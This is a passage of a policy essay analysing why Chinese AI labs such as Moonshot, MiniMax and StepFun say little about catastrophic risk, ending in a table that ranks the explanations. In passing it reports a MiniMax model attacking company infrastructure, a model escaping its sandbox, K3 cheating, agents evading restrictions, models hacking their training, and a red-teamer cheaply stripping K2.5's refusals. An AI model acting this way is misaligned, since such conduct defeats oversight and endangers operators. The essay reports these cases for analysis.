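Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. In a crowded market, a start-up that delays a release for safety tests may lose customers to a cheaper rival. Computing power is also scarce. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told AGI-Next that American computing power might exceed China's by one to two orders of magnitude, and that delivering existing products used up most of what his team had. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, an account of spring 2026 visits to Moonshot, Zhipu and others, reports that every lab wanted more Nvidia chips.

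The shortage of computing power means that a safety programme of a given size takes a larger share of what a company has. A programme that used 1% of an American developer's computing power would use 10% at a company with a tenth as much. At a company with a hundredth as much it would use everything, which no start-up would accept, however worried its founder was.

But many useful tests are cheap. UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated network attack ten times, which would have cost at most $15,000 at Moonshot's launch prices. The red-teamer who removed K2.5's refusals spent less than $500 on computing. A shortage of skilled people to design the tests probably limits testing more than a shortage of chips, since a biology test needs someone who knows which laboratory steps are hard. Companies also don't need chips to write a safety framework.

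If money were the main obstacle, safety work should grow with a company's funding. Moonshot's safety work did grow after its valuation rose more than tenfold, though much else changed in those months. But MiniMax delayed the release of M4's weights after its share price had fallen sharply, even though this precaution could drive users away. xAI has much more computing power than any of the three and still received an F.

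Investors don't always punish a company for talking about danger. Thorbecke notes that Anthropic warned of existential risks in the prospectus for its share sale. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic has always sold itself as the careful developer and has customers who value that. Zhipu is more like the three companies. Zhang Peng signed the superintelligence statement within months of Zhipu's listing, which a founder afraid of investors would not have done.

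Competition and scarcity therefore explain limited testing and short release cycles fairly well, but they don't explain why there is no two-page rule about when to withhold a model.

### Talk of danger is costly for an open-weight business

If a company says its model is dangerous, people will reasonably ask why it is giving the weights away. If this is why the companies say so little, we would expect them to emphasize the benefits of openness and to say least about danger just before a release.

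The companies do emphasize the benefits of open weights. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers promote open weights partly because security teams can inspect the models, alter them and use them for defence. Moonshot made this argument for K3.1 Pro.

The rest of the prediction fails. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's hacking scores in the same post where it promised to release the model's weights. MiniMax still planned to release M4 when it disclosed that the model had attacked the company's infrastructure. Both disclosures came after the Chinese government had proposed banning the export of AI technology for writing malware, so admitting to such abilities carried a new legal risk. The admissions may even have helped the companies commercially, because a model that breaks out of its sandbox sounds powerful.

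Some Chinese developers may also see a release as easier to reverse than Americans do. Chinese regulation focuses on the services companies run. The Cognitive Revolution's host found officials and researchers confident that they could contain a bad release within China by putting pressure on cloud providers and removing downloads. "The Chinese internet does forget", he says. A developer who shares that confidence isn't hiding a danger to protect the business. But the confidence is misplaced outside China, where no government has such control over the internet.

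ByteDance would be a good test because Interconnects describes it as the only leading Chinese lab that keeps its models closed. If open weights were the reason companies say so little, ByteDance should say more about catastrophic risk than Moonshot does. But the Future of Life Institute did not grade ByteDance, and a fair comparison would also have to account for its size and its large consumer business.

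### Warnings sound like an American argument for holding China back

Lin found that many people in China saw Amodei's call to slow down as self-serving. Kwan Yee Ng, an analyst at Concordia AI, told Lin that the proposal looks hypocritical from a Chinese perspective, because American export controls already slow China down and Amodei supports them. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's warnings part of a Cold War script. A Chinese founder who repeated them would seem to side with a competitor that wants to limit the founder's own supply of chips.

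Moonshot has particular reason to be careful. The White House accused it of copying an Anthropic model, and the US Treasury threatened it with sanctions. Anything it said about Kimi being dangerous could be used to argue for a trade ban.

The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. A founder who wants to sound responsible in China might therefore talk about fraud or disinformation before rogue AI.

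This explains well why none of the three founders is known to have backed a slowdown since September, but it explains much less about earlier years. In February 2024, Zhang Xiaojun asked Yang about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, in Chinese, for a Chinese audience. Hinton was retired, had no company to protect and wasn't asking for limits on China, yet Yang still didn't say whether he thought people could keep control. The explanation also doesn't account for the companies' silence on tests, because a company can measure whether its model helps with a pathogen without agreeing with Amodei.

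Zhang Peng's signature on the superintelligence statement also counts against this explanation, because an American organization wrote the statement. But he signed it before the disputes of 2026 and might find it harder to sign now.

### They discuss the same matters in other words

Qian's essay is about self-improvement rather than safety. She argues that American labs expect AGI to come from AI that writes better AI, while many Chinese scientists expect it to need robots and long experience of the physical world. Chinese labs nevertheless do much of the same work without using the American term for it, "recursive self-improvement". In February 2026, for example, MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code, and a state-backed institute in Shanghai has reported a system that found more than 100 new model designs in two days.

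She doesn't think they are hiding anything. Automating programming is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, so engineers have no reason to announce a theory of AGI when they work on it. Outsiders who search only for the American terms will miss the work.

Jiang's plan for StepFun closely fits her account, since he too expects AGI to come from models that see and act. Someone who expects this kind of slow, physical progress has less reason to fear a sudden loss of control than someone who expects software to improve itself within months, so a different forecast may explain some of the silence. Qian adds that circumstances may partly shape the forecast, because a country with many factories and few advanced chips has an incentive to believe that factories matter more.

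A wider search turns up some of the missing concern about danger, which suggests that vocabulary is only part of the problem. In a paper about computing infrastructure, DeepSeek's engineers wrote about agents evading restrictions. Olive Song of MiniMax talked about models that "hack" their training. StepFun penalized invented citations, but as a matter of quality. The ambiguous word *anquan* obscures more of this concern, as the Carnegie Endowment warned in 2024.

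But these examples are about cheating and damaged machines, and hardly ever about catastrophe. Chinese has words for catastrophe, and official documents use them. Moonshot and MiniMax have also begun to use the American term in their launch posts, but without the worry that usually comes with it in the United States.

Qian's argument is therefore right about what the companies build but explains little of their silence about danger. If anything, it makes the silence more worrying, because it means the companies are closer to automating AI research than their public statements suggest.

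### Few of their staff come from the circles that shaped Western safety concern

Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, told Thompson that the science fiction they read when young deeply shaped the people building AI in the West. The Cognitive Revolution's host adds that Western safety research grew out of small non-profits, where a few people with an unpopular idea could persuade one rich donor to support them for years. China has no such sector, and its safety researchers mostly work in universities. The host asked a Chinese professor who has published widely on AI safety whether colleagues talked over lunch about their estimates of the chance of doom. The professor said they didn't, and wondered whether Americans really did.

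Interconnects gives the most direct account of researchers at the companies. It reports that far fewer Chinese researchers than American ones had developed views on the long-term social risks of their models. Questions about how models should behave simply confused the Chinese researchers, as if the questions were "a category error". Many of the people building the models were still students, and they saw their job as making the best model they could.

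The author first put this down to humility, then corrected the article to say that these researchers had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change. The correction matters because it attributes the cause to the political conditions the researchers work in rather than to their interests. An employee of one of the labs replied in the comments that building superintelligence takes people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence", and that a pure engineering mindset, "and also … power", often overwhelms broader perspectives. Such criticism from inside the labs is rare, though the commenter is anonymous and doesn't name the lab.

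#### How far to trust the visits

Short visits to the labs are a poor way to find out what their researchers fear. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, which covers meetings at Moonshot, MiniMax and other companies, warns that the hosts were trying hard to make a good impression. Interconnected (2026), another visitor's account, says some of the conversations took place in large conference rooms that made the guests look like foreign dignitaries. A researcher who worried about catastrophe might not say so to a foreign writer in front of colleagues. None of these visitors lists StepFun among the companies they saw.

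Other observers disagree that the ideas are unfamiliar. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that Chinese researchers have read the science fiction and heard the predictions of doom, and that many younger ones follow the debate on X. One big Chinese technology company has an agent that reports daily on American discussion of AI safety. Yang himself has a doctorate from an American university.

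The companies could also hire or consult AI safety specialists nearby. By October 2025 Concordia AI had counted about 31 Chinese research groups with several papers on AI safety, and Beijing and Shanghai, where the three companies have their headquarters, were among the leading cities. By mid-2026 Chinese researchers were publishing 50 to 60 AI safety papers a month, up from a couple a month in 2023. Concordia AI also helps some leading Chinese developers write safety frameworks.

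#### Who does the safety work

All three companies have people who do some safety work, usually as part of training the models. The advantage is that the people who find a fault can fix it. But a team that has to deliver a model every month or so is badly placed to argue for delaying one.

None of the three appears to have publicly named a head of safety or described a team that works on catastrophic risk. When MiniMax signed the Chinese industry pledge, it promised to appoint someone responsible for safety, but it doesn't appear to have said who that is. There is no public count of the three companies' safety staff or job openings, so outsiders can't tell whether they employ a few specialists or dozens.

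The Cognitive Revolution reports that five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. Since all ten recruit from much the same universities, their staff's background can't explain why only half of them publish. Similarly, xAI hired from the same circles as OpenAI and Anthropic but still received an F.

### Why Moonshot acted in October

Moonshot decided to weaken K3.1 Pro three months after K3 had brought the company close to the best American models. Xu could say that Moonshot had finally become able to feel the risk. But in those three months the company had also faced two government tests, a threat of sanctions, a report that K3 had cheated and a BBC story about biological weapons. China had published its strictest safety framework and proposed export controls on hacking technology. Moonshot was also richer, and it was preparing to sell shares to investors who might dislike a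 scandal.

An event that is about equally likely under several explanations is only weak evidence for one over the others. Suppose, using invented figures, that Moonshot had a 60% chance of acting by October if nearness to the frontier was what mattered, and a 50% chance if outside pressure was. Someone who started at even odds between the two explanations should be only about 55% confident in the first after seeing Moonshot act.

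Moonshot's choice of risk is more informative, and it favours outside pressure over closeness to the frontier as the explanation. K3 was far behind the American models at writing exploits, while K2.5 had matched them on weapons-related knowledge. If closeness to the frontier decided what Moonshot worried about, biology should have come first. The company chose hacking, which the British and American governments had tested for and Chinese officials wanted to control.

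Another possible reason is that companies simply respond to the dangers their ordinary product tests happen to reveal. Those tests will reveal skill at hacking long before they reveal skill in virology. Moonshot says it saw hacking ability rise as it trained K3.1 Pro, because programming tests come close to measuring it. It has published no equivalent measurement for biology.

### How the explanations rank

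The table puts the explanations in order of support. The order is a judgement, and the first three are close together.

| Explanation | What it explains best | Main evidence against | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models seem too far behind | Little concern before mid-2026; StepFun's inaction since | K2.5's weapons-related abilities; fewer published tests after K2 | Fairly strong |
| The state sets safety rules | No published frameworks | Moonshot and MiniMax set conditions of their own | Fairly strong |
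| Founders expect no catastrophe | Yang's optimism | Yang now admits a threat to humanity | Fairly strong if "expect to manage it" |
| Money, competition and chips | Thin tests and short release cycles | Cheap tests are missing too; xAI's F | Moderate |
| Staff come from other circles | Researchers' lack of interest in long-term risk | Knowledge and specialists are close at hand | Moderate |
| Warnings sound American | No support for a slowdown in 2026 | Yang's evasions in 2024 | Moderate for 2026, weak before |
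| They use other words | Unlabelled work on self-improvement | They now use the American term without the worry | Weak on danger |
| Open weights make candour costly | Praise for openness | Both disclosures came with plans to release weights | Weak |

The leading explanation has the most first-hand support, because it comes from engineers and safety specialists. It also implies that the companies would become more cautious as their models improved, which could have proved false but held for two of the three. The idea that the companies are deferring to the state rests more on inference, but it best explains why Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments and then published no framework.

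We can't distinguish some pairs of explanations on this evidence. A founder who thinks AI is controllable will behave the same way as one who thinks only that today's models are too weak to be dangerous, until the models are strong. Deference to the state and fear of sounding American both lead companies to use the official wording. A shortage of money or of interested recruits leaves a company with few safety staff.

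The explanations are also harder to test for some of the companies than for others. Yang has given enough answers for outsiders to judge his reasons with some confidence. Yan has said so little that the best evidence for MiniMax is what it did with M4. For StepFun, there is almost no evidence to favor one explanation over another. It had the weakest of the three latest models, a state investor and a business built on devices, and there is no record of anyone asking its chief executive about catastrophe. Any one of these could be enough to explain why the company says so little.
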